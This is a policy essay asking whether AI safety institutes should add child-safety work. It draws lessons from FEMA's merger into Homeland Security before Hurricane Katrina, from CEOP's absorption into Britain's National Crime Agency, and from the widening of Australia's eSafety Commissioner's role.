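Adding subjects one at a time can overload an institute even when each addition looks reasonable. If every extra subject in the example is as valuable as child safety and takes eight staff in overhead, the first raises the total from 30 to 30.3 and the second to 30.4. A third lowers it to 30.2, and a fourth lowers it to 29.7, which is worse than working on catastrophic risk alone, even though the fourth subject is just as important as the first.

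The Cato Institute's *Structured to Fail* reviews a book by Christopher Carrigan about regulators whose duties sometimes conflicted. His cases include the American agency responsible for offshore drilling at the time of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and the Japanese nuclear regulator that also had to promote nuclear power. These cases are suggestive, but famous failures can't show whether agencies with a single duty fail less often. Comparing the same work before and after its organisation changed gives better evidence.

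### FEMA inside Homeland Security

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) handles hurricanes, floods and other disasters in the United States. In 2003 it joined the new Department of Homeland Security, which Congress had created after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Two and a half years later Hurricane Katrina killed more than 1,300 people, and the federal response was slow and confused.

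The department's own inspectors thought the two were connected. *A Performance Review of FEMA's Disaster Management Activities* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2006) found that preparing for terrorism had "overshadowed" preparing for natural hazards, "both in perception and in application", and traced difficulties in the response to weaknesses in FEMA's grants, staffing, training and planning.

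The grant figures support this. GAO found that almost three-quarters of the grant money for first responders in 2005 went to three programmes for preventing or responding to terrorism. The two largest had grown about fifteenfold since 2001, from $130 million to nearly $2 billion. Twelve of the 15 emergencies that officials used for national planning were terrorist attacks. *A Failure of Initiative* reports that federal officials refused a request from New Orleans' head of homeland security to buy inexpensive flat-bottomed boats for flood rescues.

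The committee also describes a "brain drain" of disaster specialists from FEMA after 2002, and the department moved most of FEMA's preparedness work to other offices. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, claimed that its basic operating budget had fallen by 14.8 per cent since the merger. His figure calls for some caution because he was campaigning to get the lost work back, but he wrote much of this before Katrina, when he had no disaster to excuse.

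There is a fair case on the other side. Grants for all types of hazard also rose, though more slowly, so much of the money for terrorism was new rather than taken from flood preparation. GAO found that 30 of the 36 abilities the department wanted first responders to have were useful for both terrorism and natural disasters. The House committee thought FEMA's response was in some respects its largest ever, and that the storm had overwhelmed a system that could have coped with a smaller one.

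The merger is also hard to separate from the attacks that led to it. Congress wrote the focus on terrorism into the grant laws, and might have done so even if FEMA had stayed independent. The Congressional Research Service's *Proposed Transfer of FEMA to the Department of Homeland Security* points out that the argument over how to divide resources between natural disasters and security was already decades old. Presidents may also have other motives for a merger. *Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, 2006) suggests that earlier reorganisations helped presidents gain control of functions unrelated to the stated purpose.

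The emphasis on terrorism lasted much longer than the crisis. After Katrina, Congress returned the preparedness work to FEMA and gave the agency legal protection inside the department. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2008) noted that FEMA had made progress in many areas but was still not fully prepared for a catastrophe. Yet Fortune's *FEMA spends more preparing for terrorism than hurricanes* (2020) reports that about 75 per cent of FEMA's preparedness grants still went to programmes linked to terrorism in 2019. Two hurricanes had caused more than $50 billion of damage the year before.

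Natural disasters received far more money after they happened than before, with about $30 billion a year going to relief and rebuilding between 2005 and 2019. A government might similarly pay readily for police and counselling after AI harms children, but neglect the testing that could have prevented some of the harm.

Two differences weaken the analogy with AI safety institutes. Terrorism had just killed almost 3,000 people when it displaced FEMA's other work, whereas no AI catastrophe has happened. FEMA was also a small part of a department with about 170,000 employees, most of them in law enforcement and security.

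FEMA's history shows work on deliberate attacks displacing work on harms that nobody intended. It doesn't show rare dangers displacing everyday ones, because Katrina was itself a catastrophe. An AI safety institute that drifted in the same way would focus on weapons misuse, cyberattacks and perhaps CSAM, because all of them have an offender. It would give less attention to loss of control and to chatbots that encourage self-harm.

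### CEOP inside the National Crime Agency

Britain's Child Exploitation and Online Protection Centre (CEOP) is a closer match in subject. It opened in 2006 to pursue people who abuse children online, and became part of the new National Crime Agency in October 2013. Community Care's *CEOP merger to go ahead with some concessions* reports that its chief executive, Jim Gamble, had resigned over the plan three years earlier, warning of more bureaucracy and higher costs. Campaigners were split on the merger, and the director of the charity ECPAT UK feared that the new agency would sideline work to protect children, according to CYP Now's *Campaigners split on plans for National Crime Agency to take on child exploitation work*.

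The Home Office responded in *Child protection takes lead role in national crime agency* by promising that CEOP would keep its name, a separate budget and control of its operations. *The National Crime Agency*, a UK government fact sheet from January 2013, extended these promises to six commitments, including authority over its own budget, outside partners in its governance and the right to raise money from donors. CEOP would be one of the National Crime Agency's four commands, and the whole agency would have a legal duty to safeguard children.

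Staffing roughly tripled after the merger. CEOP brought 99 posts into the agency, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Home Office*. It later had 129 core posts, and the agency had another 174 for work on child sexual exploitation, in CEOP and its supporting teams. The extra posts came with £10 million the Prime Minister had announced in December 2014, more than CEOP's entire Home Office grant before the merger.

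The comparison may overstate the growth because it starts just after a cut. Open Rights Group's *Child Exploitation and Online Protection Centre* cites a BBC report that the Home Office had cut CEOP's funding by 10 per cent, to £6.1 million, a few months before the merger. Still, CEOP's funding was cut while it was outside the agency and grew once it was inside, which is the opposite of what Gamble's supporters would have expected. The growth probably had more to do with a Prime Minister's interest than with the six promises, since none of them guaranteed an increase.

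CEOP's separate identity weakened. In March 2014 a minister described it as "fully integrated" in the National Crime Agency, according to UKPOL's *Mr Tom Watson* (2014). The agency has since told Parliament that CEOP's work belongs to a Vulnerabilities Command, which also covers modern slavery and human trafficking. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether CEOP had published statistics in its research reports since 2013, the government pointed to publications about the agency as a whole, in an answer also on Parallel Parliament. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether CEOP has kept the budget that ministers promised it. An AI safety institute with a guaranteed share of its budget for children would need to publish separate accounts, or that share could disappear without anyone noticing.

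CEOP hadn't always done good work when it was independent either. In 2012, when it still ran its own operations under an older crime agency, it received intelligence from the Canadian authorities. The IPCC, then the police watchdog for England and Wales, found in 2016 that CEOP had handled that intelligence poorly.

The police inspectorate's *National Crime Agency*, based on visits in the first half of 2025, concluded that CEOP's parent agency lacked the resources to meet all the government's demands, even though its workforce had grown by 21 per cent in five years. About a fifth of the agency's money came from outside sources that had ring-fenced it for particular purposes. The inspectors found that this made it harder to plan ahead and respond to new threats, which is a drawback of protecting each subject's funding separately. They didn't say that child protection had suffered more than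 other work.

The workload from online abuse has risen, so even a larger staff than in 2013 could be too small. The agency's referrals of suspected cases to police forces rose by 66 per cent in a year, to 20,704 in 2024, according to Police Professional's *Forces struggling to keep pace with rising online child sexual abuse* (2026).

CEOP's experience is encouraging for work on CSAM but is of little use for predicting what would happen to work on chatbots. CEOP could count its results, such as the 1,644 arrests that the 2013 fact sheet credited to its work over five years, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests that countable work would survive. A team studying whether chatbots weaken children's attachments would have nothing similar to show a minister after five years. CEOP had also never been fully independent, so its history is evidence about a child-protection unit changing hosts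 rather than losing its independence.

### Australia's eSafety Commissioner

The Australian government widened its online safety regulator's role beyond children in 2017. Parliament then gave the regulator powers over intimate images shared without consent, and later over serious online abuse of adults.

The office kept working on children. Besides acting on companion chatbots, it has enforced Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s since December 2025. In its 2023 budget, the government also raised the office's basic funding from A$10.3 million to A$42.5 million a year. The total doesn't show how much goes to children, but the social media ban is such a large task that adults may now get less attention than children.

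This is some evidence that a wider remit need not displace work on children. But the new duties suited the office, because staff who knew how to get a platform to remove bullying of a child could use many of the same skills for abuse of an adult. In Biber's terms, the old and new work were complements, which is much less true of chatbot studies and weapons tests. The office's budget also grew with its duties. An institute with 100 staff and no new money would have to move some of them onto a child-safety team.
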